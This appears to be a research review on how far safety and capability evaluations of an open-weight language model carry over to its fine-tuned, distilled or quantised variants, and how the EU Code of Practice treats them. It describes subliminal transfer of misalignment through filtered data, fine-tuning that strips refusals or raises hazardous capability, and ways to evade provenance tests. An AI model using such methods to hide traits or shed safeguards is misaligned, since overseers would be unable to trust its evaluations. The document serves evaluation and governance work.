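To find an accidental trigger, an evaluator needs some idea of what was in the training data, and many model cards give little or no information about it. The parent model may offer a few hints about where to look. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly predicted a variant's score on each test question from the parent's internal activity as it processed that question. These predictions are not enough to clear a variant without testing it.

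### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning. They distilled one copy of a model, the teacher, into another copy, the student. The researchers told the teacher in a system prompt that it loved a particular animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a properly formatted list and fine-tuned the student on the rest. Afterwards the student named owls as its favourite animal more often than a control student did, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers. They reported that misalignment could pass between models in a similar way.

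van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to politicians. A control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and a student of a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. Inspecting the data would probably not have helped. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.50 is guessing.

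However, the effect varied widely. It was weaker in Google's Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral-8B. It was also weaker when the teacher produced chess moves instead of numbers. For a few animals, including elephants and dogs, the Qwen student became less likely to name the teacher's favourite. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for one trait can miss what the student has learned.

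Transfer also depends on the training method and prompts. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. The system prompt also had a large effect. One Qwen student, trained to like wolves under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt. Under Qwen's default prompt, it mentioned them in 0.9%, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

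The claim in that title is probably too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a very small research model. They also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. When both were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, only 19% of students exceeded every control, by a median of 0.8 points.

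Transfer between unrelated families was about as rare in Tang and colleagues' small models, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between larger ones. Its Qwen students named cats 2.0% of the time before training with a cat-loving OLMo teacher and 1.2% afterward. So transfer does not strictly require a shared base, but it is usually weak without one.

This matters most for distilled variants. If a teacher model has a bad propensity, its students could have it too, especially those built on the same base model, and filtering the training data would not reliably prevent this. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studies chains in which each model learns from the one before, and finds that a trait that reaches the first student fades only slowly in later ones. Most of these experiments use harmless preferences, such as favourite animals, so it is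 unclear how often a dangerous trait would spread by accident.

### Adding and removing capability

People who rely on a parent model's capability test often assume that adding a capability is harder than removing one. If that were always true, no model fine-tuned from the parent could score higher than it did, and evaluators who found the parent too weak to be dangerous could conclude the same about all its fine-tuned versions.

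Fine-tuning can easily make a model less capable. All the published variants that Han and Takahashi tested scored lower on general knowledge or reasoning, by 0.6 to 16.9 points, and presumably few of their makers wanted that. But a lower score does not prove that a model has lost an ability. The Qwen models that answered everything with a single letter had fallen into a fixed format, and a different prompt or a little more training might get them to write prose again.

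Fine-tuning can also easily raise a model's score on a narrow task. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, the eight-billion-weight Llama model went from 45.9% to 68.5% on school mathematics and from 48.1% to 74.1% on the harder science questions. Part of such a gain can come from learning the expected answer format. The smallest Llama model went from 42.1%, which is worse than guessing, to 87.3% on questions with only two possible answers, so its first score probably understated its ability. Whether a gain comes from format or new ability, an outside evaluator who tested only the parent model would have underestimated what someone could get from it with modest effort.

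The same can happen in dangerous fields. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless-looking material made open models more capable in a hazardous area of science. Screening the training data for harmful content would not have flagged those variants.

The gains from fine-tuning seem to be limited. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that when OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models towards dangerous uses, they improved, especially in biology, but on average still performed below the company's closed model o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the larger model did not reach the company's "High" risk threshold in biology or cyber security, even when fine-tuned with OpenAI's own training tools. These results are for particular models, though, and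 a developer with ample resources can go much further, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

The assumption is therefore about right for broad ability, which takes a lot of data and computing to build and which careless fine-tuning can erode. But it is wrong for narrow skills that the parent model already partly has, which may include the skills that worry evaluators most.

### Which results carry over

General capability carries over best from a parent model to its fine-tuned variants. If a variant was trained for something unrelated, the parent's score on general knowledge and reasoning is a reasonable estimate of the variant's, though it is more likely to be slightly too high than too low. The evidence for this is moderately good but comes mainly from small models. Performance in the field the variant was trained in can't be estimated this way and requires a new test.

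Refusal results carry over poorly from a base model to its fine-tuned variants. This is the best-supported finding of all, and several teams have reached it using different models and data. The direction of the change remains uncertain, since some variants become safer and others begin to refuse harmless requests. Quantising a model can also weaken its safeguards. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which storing weights in two bits weakened them more than storing weights in four or eight.

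Propensity results are harder to judge. Most of the smaller models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study were about as well aligned after training on insecure code as after training on secure code, so broad misalignment isn't a normal result of fine-tuning. But the exceptions were severe and concentrated in the largest models, and standard questions can miss them. A parent model's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a large variant will behave well when no outsider has seen the variant's training data.

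It would help evaluators to know an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that provides such a limit and doubt that one will arrive soon, because the effect of fine-tuning depends on data that the parent model's evaluator has not yet seen.

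## Tracing a variant's parent and measuring how far it has changed

An evaluator who wants to apply a parent model's results to a variant has to know which model the parent is and how far the variant has changed from it. Most models on Hugging Face have incomplete records or none, but tests on a model's weights or output can often identify its family. Measuring the change is harder because the available measures can disagree, and the most informative ones require testing the variant anyway.

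### What uploaders declare

Uploaders supply the tag that names a model's parent, so the tag is only as reliable as they are. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) collected the records of 1.8 million models and found that only 50,156 (2.79%) had a model tree, which shows how a model is related to others. About 550,000 had no information beyond a name, and nearly 400,000 were empty.

To find missing links, they worked backwards from Hugging Face's lists of the models tagged as fine-tunes of a given model. They also used software to find phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2" in models' descriptions. The finished map contains 334,020 models, still less than a fifth of the total.

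Guessing a missing parent from similar records would be risky. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent have, on average, more similar metadata than a parent and its child, so the closest match may well be a sibling. Records are also unreliable when an uploader has a reason to lie. To avoid another company's licence terms, for example, a start-up could fine-tune that company's model and claim to have trained its own from scratch.

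### Tests on the weights

An evaluator who can download both models can compare their weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units whose order is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections wouldn't change the model's output. Two models trained from separate random starting weights are therefore unlikely to have similar units in the same positions, but a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order.

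*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units sit in the same positions. It gives the exact probability that two unrelated models would show at least that much alignment by chance, so the evaluator can choose the false-alarm rate in advance.

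The researchers tried the test on 21 models with the same design as Llama-7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them. For each of these pairs, the probability of getting such a result from unrelated models was too small for the computer to represent. One of the models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), over a third of the amount used for Llama 2 itself. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2-70B. It did not link two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

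Someone could defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. A second test allows for that by matching the units twice, using two sets of internal signals that any shuffle would have to rearrange in the same way, and checking whether the two matchings agree. It also works on models of different designs, and it still recognised a Llama 2 variant after the researchers had retrained part of one of its 32 blocks from scratch. The result has no mathematical guarantee, but it behaved like a true probability across 141 unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues also used this method to match individual layers, and worked out which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

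Both tests need the weights of both models, so outsiders can't use them on a private variant. The tests also show only that two models are related. They can give the same result for a parent, a sibling or a grandparent, and for a lightly or heavily altered model.

### Tests on the output

An evaluator without a variant's weights can still test for a suspected parent by sending prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gave models short random prompts and recorded the next token each produced. It counted how often the variant's token matched the suspected parent's and how often it matched those of unrelated control models. If the parent matched significantly more often than every control, it declared a link between the variant and the parent.

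They tried the test on two collections of models from Hugging Face. In the table, precision is the share of declared links that were real, and recall is the share of real links the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, 1–4 billion weights | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion weights | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

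More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test also picked up weaker similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered more than the number of prompts. With only four controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which were a more varied group.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) looked for shared mistakes to test whether one model was a variant of another. Good models give many of the same right answers, so agreement on those is weak evidence of a link. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they picked 40 that the parent consistently got wrong and that an unrelated model usually answered differently. They then checked whether the suspected variant made the same mistakes as the parent. The method requires the parent's probabilities for each option but only ordinary text from the variant, so it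 can work on a variant available only through a paid service.

On 770 pairs from 56 public models, the new method detected 87.8% of the related pairs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Nikolić and colleagues' test detected 19.4% of the same pairs at that rate. Much of the difference came from formatting, because many of the comparisons paired a parent given plain text with a variant given text formatted as a chat. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods detected 81.6% and the new method detected 89.8%.

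A false-alarm rate of 1% is low enough for confirming a suspected parent but too high for finding an unknown one among many candidates. If an evaluator compared a variant with 100 unrelated candidates, one would match by chance on average. The Qwen family gained roughly 200 variants a day in early 2026, so comparing each of them with 100 unrelated candidates would produce about 200 false leads a day.

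Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, found a way to avoid testing models in pairs. They ran 1,018 models on the same 10,000 short texts and recorded the probability that each model gave to each text. After taking logarithms and subtracting averages, they had a list of 10,000 numbers, q, for each model. The distance between two lists approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

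KL(model 1, model 2) ≈ ‖q₁ − q₂‖² / (2 × number of texts)

Adding a model to the map takes one run through the texts, no matter how many models are already there. But the evaluator needs the probabilities it assigns to them, which usually requires access to the model's weights.

This map is a good way to find duplicates but a poor way to establish parentage. Many families do form clusters on it. Nine of the ten models nearest to Llama-3-8B have Llama 3 in their names, and the nearest, at a distance of almost zero, appears to be a re-upload. But the ten nearest neighbours of codegemma-2b, a coding model from Google's Gemma family, are all coding models from other families. Conversely, Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's output differed more from Llama 2's than the output of two unrelated models did, even though CodeLlama descends from Llama 2.

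### Merged and distilled models

Nikolić and colleagues' test returns only the most similar candidate, so it can find at most one parent of a merged model. Weight tests can do better when the maker has copied whole parts. For example, Zhu and colleagues showed that StripedHyena-Nous-7B shares some of its components with Mistral-7B. But if someone has averaged two relatives, the merged model will probably test as related to both and to their common ancestor, and the tests won't show how much came from each. Even a complete list of parents would not give the evaluator a result to reuse, because nobody tested the mixture.

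Distillation is a bigger problem because a student that started from its own random weights has none of its teacher's, so Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent by definition. Zhang and colleagues included distilled models in their benchmark, but they treated the model each student started from as its parent. A Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers, for example, counts as a Mistral. Their detection rate therefore doesn't show that the method can find a teacher. Evaluators depend on the developer to disclose that a model like Inkling learned partly from Kimi K2.5's output.

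Both output tests also assume that the variant's maker isn't trying to hide its origin. A maker who knew what kinds of questions the evaluator would ask could train the variant to answer them differently from its parent.

### Distance between capability profiles

Once evaluators know a variant's parent, they can measure how far the variant has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose either measuring the change in behaviour directly or estimating it from how the variant was made. They wrote their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, to help decide when a modified model should count as a new one under the EU's AI Act.

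Their preferred direct measure uses capability profiles. A profile gives a model's level in each of four broad cognitive domains, based on how difficult a task it can handle. There are two simple ways to compare a parent's profile, C, with a variant's, V:

L1 = |C₁ − V₁| + |C₂ − V₂| + |C₃ − V₃| + |C₄ − V₄|

L∞ = the largest of those four differences

Suppose the parent's profile is (4.0, 3.5, 3.8, 4.2) and the variant's is (4.0, 3.4, 3.8, 3.2). The differences are 0, 0.1, 0 and 1.0, so L1 is 1.1 and L∞ is 1.0. A second variant, with the profile (3.7, 3.2, 3.5, 4.0), is slightly lower on every score. Its L1 is also 1.1, but its L∞ is only 0.3.

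Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1 because it adds up over successive changes, as long as they don't reverse one another. If someone fine-tuned the first variant again and its second score fell by a further 0.6, L1 would rise to 1.7, while L∞ would stay at 1.0. L∞ is more useful for spotting a large shift in a single capability, which L1 can't distinguish from several small ones.

Both distances ignore direction, so a variant that gained a full level would look the same as one that lost a full level. Safety evaluators usually worry more about gains. The profile also measures broad domains, so a large jump in a narrow skill, such as attacking software, might barely alter it. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to know whether a model has changed across many tasks.

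### Agreement on individual answers

The other direct measure compares the models question by question. Chance-adjusted probability agreement, or CAPA, which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025, asks how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To find the observed agreement on a multiple-choice question, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions goes into the formula. If every question has k options, and p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, then:

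expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

CAPA is 1 when the models always choose the same option with complete certainty, 0 when they agree as often as independent models would, and negative when they agree less often than that.

For example, suppose the parent and the variant each get eight of ten four-option questions right and are always certain of their answers. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.653. CAPA then depends on which mistakes the variant makes.

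| The variant's two mistakes | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions as the parent, same wrong answers | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Same questions, different wrong answers | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| Two other questions | 0.6 | −0.15 |

An uncertain model can have a low CAPA score even when compared with an exact copy of itself. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the right answer on every question and 0.1 to each of the other three answers. Its observed and expected agreement with the copy are both 0.52, so CAPA is 0. This is an extreme case, but an evaluator should compare the parent with itself before deciding that a low score shows a change.

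### When the measures disagree

In the ten-question example, CAPA fell from 1.00 to −0.15 while accuracy stayed at 80%. If the new mistakes were on questions of the same difficulty as the old ones, the capability profile wouldn't change.

CAPA can also stay high when a variant learns to do a class of task that its parent couldn't. Suppose a parent gets 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right but fails all ten questions at one level of difficulty. If a variant gives the same answers except that it gets those ten right, CAPA between the two models is 0.97.

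*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) compared ten public fine-tunes with their parents on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven areas. Each variant answered between 6% and 14% of the questions differently from its parent, but overall accuracy changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. A variant adapted for Russian changed 14.1% of its answers to questions in English.

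Some disagreement between a variant's answers and its parent's is noise. Usama and Qadir reran the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with the questions grouped into different batches, and 0.7% to 1.0% of the multiple-choice answers changed because of tiny numerical differences. In open-ended chat, the same kind of rerun changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses. Comparing individual answers therefore works much better for multiple-choice questions than for conversation.

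CAPA and capability profiles may not show that a variant has stopped refusing harmful requests. A variant could match its parent on every benchmark question, with a CAPA of 1 and a profile distance of 0, and still answer harmful requests that the parent refused, because the benchmark contained no such requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave that to future work. An evaluator could also compare the models' responses to harmful requests, treating "refused" and "complied" as the two possible answers, but this amounts to running a refusal test on the variant.

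### Cheaper proxies

Direct measures don't save much work, because the evaluator has to test the variant to calculate them. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore consider proxies, which are facts about the alteration that might predict its effect. These include its cost and compute, the amount and variety of the training data, and the size of the change to the weights. The European Commission's guidelines already use compute as a proxy, with a threshold for the alteration of one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

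No single proxy suits every kind of variant. Quantising takes no training and almost no computing, so the only useful measure is how much it reduces precision. In fine-tuning, the same amount of computing can have different effects depending on whether the developer trains an adapter or all the weights.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a way to find out how well a proxy works, which they don't claim to know for any proxy yet. A researcher would choose one method of alteration, apply it to several models while systematically varying its settings, and check whether the settings predicted how far each capability profile moved. To study quantising, for example, the researcher could store GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B at eight, six and four bits and test each version. If the number of bits predicted the change well enough, a regulator could convert a limit on profile distance into a limit on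 bits. Those three models are old and small, so someone would need to repeat the experiment on current ones.

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows this protocol. Usama and Qadir's study is probably the closest, but it measured changed answers instead of capability profiles. They trained 256 variants of six models, which had 1.5 to 72 billion weights, and their results are discouraging for proxies based on data or computing.

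In one experiment, Usama and Qadir used 2,000 news articles to teach Qwen2.5-7B to file science and technology stories under business. They fine-tuned all the weights at three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. At the lowest rate, 15.4% of the model's answers to questions outside news classification changed, and at the highest rate, 38.3% did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 22.7% and 71.0%. Each run used the same amount of data and presumably the same amount of computing.

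Chance also made a large difference, as it had in Fraser and colleagues' experiments on refusals. Two reinforcement-learning runs taught Qwen the same rule with different random seeds, and one changed 19.7% of the unrelated answers while the other changed 8.6%.

The KL divergence between parent and variant was a much better predictor. Usama and Qadir calculated it from the probabilities the two models gave to the answer options on questions outside the training subject. Its rank correlation with the share of changed answers was 0.94, where 1 means both measures put the variants in exactly the same order. Among variants that had changed less than 6% of their answers, the correlation was 0.74.

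They also proved that a small divergence rules out a changed answer. If g is the gap between the parent's probabilities for its first and second choices, the variant can switch to another option only if:

KL ≥ g² / 2

For instance, if the parent gives 60% to one option and 30% to the next, g is 0.3, so the variant still prefers the same option if the KL divergence is below 0.045. The number of questions where a switch is possible is an upper limit on the number of changed answers. Usama and Qadir tested this by calculating the limit on one set of questions and counting the actual changes on another. Of the 99 variants with a limit below 10%, 93 had changed fewer than 5% of their answers.

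An outside evaluator with both sets of weights could use this as a quick screen, since it takes one short run per question and doesn't require knowing the right answers. However, it works only once the variant exists, and the result covers only the kind of question in the set. For example, after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B changed 3.4% of its multiple-choice answers outside mathematics. When it answered unrelated factual questions in its own words, the substance changed in 36.3% of cases, compared with 5.9% from noise alone.

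### Comparing weights and activations

Some researchers look inside the models for signs that a variant has lost its safeguards. This requires the weights of both parent and variant. An evaluator who has both can also compare activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text.

The size of the change is a poor guide to how harmful a variant has become. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of harmful answers could rise from 8% to 73% with almost no change in the distance between the variant's weights and the original's, and found a similar pattern for activations.

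The direction of the change seems more informative than its size. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions from Dolly. The model's safety score fell from about 5 to below 1 as its weights moved in directions associated with unsafe behaviour. Most of the drop came after the weights had moved some distance, so a small shift in a bad direction may do little harm.

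Activations show a similar effect. When a model refuses a request, its activations tend to shift in a particular direction, and *SafeTune* (2026) cites earlier work in which models became less safe as this "refusal direction" weakened. In principle, an evaluator could check for this weakening without collecting and grading hundreds of answers.

An evaluator who looks only at weights or only at activations may miss part of the change. As *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a layer multiplies its weights, W, by the activations it receives, h. After fine-tuning, the change in its output is approximately:

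(change in W) × h + W × (change in h)

A layer can therefore behave differently even if its own weights haven't changed, because earlier layers are sending it different activations.

Comparing activations can also show where in a model a change occurred. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) examines guard models, which check for harmful content, before and after fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca data. The success rate of attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, and the activations changed mostly in the last third of the layers. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. The strongest evidence of the change was at layer 22, and partly undoing the change there raised the rate to 22.6%.

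These findings could help explain a change an evaluator has already noticed. They are weaker support for clearing a variant without a refusal test, because they come from a few models and training sets. An evaluator would first need to know how often a check based on these findings misses a real loss of safeguards across many published variants.

### Where to set the threshold

None of these measurements can determine how much change is too much. Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to set a threshold for any of their measures and describe setting one as mostly a policy choice. The AI Act's definition of "substantial modification", a related concept for high-risk systems, doesn't contain a number either.

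The choice of threshold greatly affects the evaluator's workload. If a variant needed new tests whenever it changed more than 5% of its parent's answers, all ten of the public fine-tunes that Usama and Qadir examined would need them, but none would at a threshold of 15%. A regulator could reasonably set different thresholds for different results, such as a loose one for general knowledge and a strict one for dangerous capabilities. Refusals would need a separate measure, since a variant can lose them without crossing either threshold.

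## When rules let a variant rely on its parent's evaluation

The European Union lets some developers rely on an earlier model's evaluation. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer can release a model without an outside evaluation if the model seems no riskier than a "safe reference model". A separate European Commission guideline sets out when someone who alters another company's model takes on legal duties for it. Almost nobody who makes variants trains them enough to take on those duties.

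The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on reference models. Alibaba and Z.ai aren't on the list.

The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They compare a model with a reference model separately for each risk.

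### The reference model

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set three conditions for a safe reference model:

1. The model has been through the Code's full risk assessment, its risks were acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has its report. Alternatively, the model was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025.
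2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The exception for older models is the weakest part. It lets a model from early 2025 serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard. The exception matters less as time passes because a new model can't score meaningfully higher than its reference, so a developer could use an early-2025 model to excuse only a model that is about as weak.

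The Code presumes that developers know enough about their own models. It presumes that they know enough about another company's model only if they have everything they would need for a full assessment, including the weights. Downloading an open model may not be enough, because evaluators can also need information about training data and past test results. A company that builds on a recent Qwen model without Alibaba's help would therefore find it hard to use that model as its reference.

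### The comparison

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than the reference if it meets three further conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially raise the risk.
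3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

If Z.ai had signed the Code, for example, it couldn't have used GLM-5.2 as the reference for GLM-5.3's cyber attack risk, because GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. It might still have been able to use GLM-5.2 as the reference for the other three risks.

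The third condition covers differences in safeguards, including refusals. It depends on what the developer knows or could foresee, and a developer who never tested a fine-tuned model's refusals wouldn't know of any difference. But ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals often enough that a loss is foreseeable, so the more sensible reading is that the developer has to check, though the Code doesn't explicitly require this.

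### What the developer can skip

Signatories normally have to use qualified independent evaluators and also test the model themselves. For a similarly safe model, they need only the internal tests. The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a model could still need an outside evaluation for cyber attacks but not for biological weapons.

The developer also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, or publish a summary of its risk report. It can skip the report's six-monthly update if the model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified.

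The developer still has to send the AI Office a report justifying the choice of reference and the comparison. An outside evaluator may never see that report or even learn that the developer used the exemption. This is a serious weakness, because the exemption can remove the outside test, the free access and the public summary all at once. Evaluators can still download the model if its weights are open. The Commission can also request information, obtain access to models and recall them under enforcement powers that began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

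A developer can also go without an outside evaluation if it searches early for a qualified evaluator and finds none. Samwald and colleagues give a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators assess so few models that developers might use this exemption as often as the other one.

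A reference model can lose its status, for instance if better tests show that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped for the new model. Interest in an open model usually fades much sooner than that, so most of the new model's users could have stopped using it before an outsider tested it.

The developer may still have to act before the six months are up. A serious incident involving a "similar model", which includes the reference model, can require an updated risk report. If the new model's risks are no longer acceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. When two models are linked in this way, problems with either one should prompt a review of the other.

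### How an identical model can fail

Read literally, the benchmark condition would reject most models that are exactly as capable as their reference. Scores vary by chance, so an identical model has roughly an even chance of scoring above the reference on any one benchmark. With ten independent benchmarks, the probability that it never does so is:

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024

The "negligible margin of error" should prevent this, but the Code doesn't give a number. Suppose each benchmark has 500 questions, both models would get 60% right on average, and each model answers a separate random sample. The standard error of the difference between their scores, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is:

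√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

A one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 standard errors, or 5.1 points. An identical model would stay within that margin 95% of the time on one benchmark, but only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) on all ten. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 95% would require a margin of about 8 points.

A wider margin also makes a more capable model more likely to pass. The table compares an identical model with one that is truly 6.2 points better on one of the ten benchmarks and equal on the rest.

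| Margin on each benchmark | Identical model passes | Better model passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.004% |
| 5.1 points | 60% | 23% |
| 8 points | 95% | 68% |

None of these options is very good, and an 8-point margin is hard to call negligible. Reducing the noise would be better. If both models answer the same questions, much of the luck is common to both. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points and the 95% margin to 2.3. Using four times as many questions would then halve that margin.

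A developer could also improve its chances by running fewer benchmarks. With three benchmarks and no margin, an identical model would pass one time in eight. The benchmarks have to be relevant and up to date, but the Code doesn't set a minimum number.

It does require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which seems to conflict with the allowance for error, since a safety margin makes the condition harder to meet and an allowance makes it easier. A rule borrowed from drug trials could reconcile them. The developer would have to show, with 95% confidence, that the new model's true score is no more than a stated amount above the reference's. Noisy tests would then make the condition harder for the developer to meet.

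Suppose the stated amount were 3 points and the models again differed on 10% of the questions. An identical model would pass all ten benchmarks only about 2% of the time with 500 questions per benchmark, but about 95% of the time with 2,000. A developer that wanted the exemption would therefore have a reason to run larger tests, which might still cost much less than an outside evaluation.

### Whether small increases can add up

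Since the developer may disregard minor gains, a series of them could add up to a large one. Suppose each new release is truly 2 points better at hacking than the last, and the developer uses the 500-question benchmark with the 5.1-point margin. Each release would have an 84% chance of passing if the developer compared it with its predecessor. The fifth new release would be 10 points better than the original, and would have only a 6% chance of passing if the developer compared it with the original.

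It matters a great deal whether a similarly safe model can itself become a reference. The Code doesn't explicitly forbid this. A developer might argue that such a model has completed every part of the assessment that applied to it, and that the AI Office has its report.

The wording of the six-month rule, however, suggests that a model that used the exemption can't itself be a reference. When a reference loses its status, the developer must complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the new model's full assessment, which implies that a model that used the exemption hasn't completed the full assessment. The Code also tells signatories to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which supports the stricter reading.

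On that reading, every release has to stay close to a model that was fully assessed. The developer can raise the baseline by fully assessing a later model, but that would normally involve outside evaluators. Models from before July 2025 are exempt from the requirement, but they can't continue the drift because no new models can join that group. The AI Office could settle the question by stating that a similarly safe model can't serve as a reference.

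### Who becomes a provider

The Code's duties fall on a model's provider, usually the company that developed it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover people who modify someone else's model. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

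Hardly any fine-tuning comes close. A common estimate of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning all its weights on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens.

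If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The lower threshold is about 70,000 times the compute used for fine-tuning in the example.

Quantising, pruning and merging need little or no training, so they barely count towards the threshold. Most people who make adapters or fine-tune for a particular task also fall far below it.

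Compute is a particularly poor guide to whether a variant has lost its safeguards, since a handful of harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals. However, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the one-third test as indicative. The Commission could therefore, in principle, treat a dangerous alteration as significant even if it used little compute, though a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model for a few hours is unlikely to expect that.

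The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything a company builds from its own large training run, including later fine-tuned versions, legally counts as the same model. The company's existing duties continue, and under the Code a material change in capabilities or propensities can require an updated risk report. A modifier who crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification.

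The Code's comparison will therefore mostly help large companies that release new models of their own, since it reduces the work required for only a few powerful models. Someone who fine-tunes a Qwen model and uploads it to Hugging Face usually has no duty to arrange an outside evaluation, so the exemption makes no difference to them. Nearly all the variants on Hugging Face have no required test. The original developer still has some responsibility if it has signed the Code, because its safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning.

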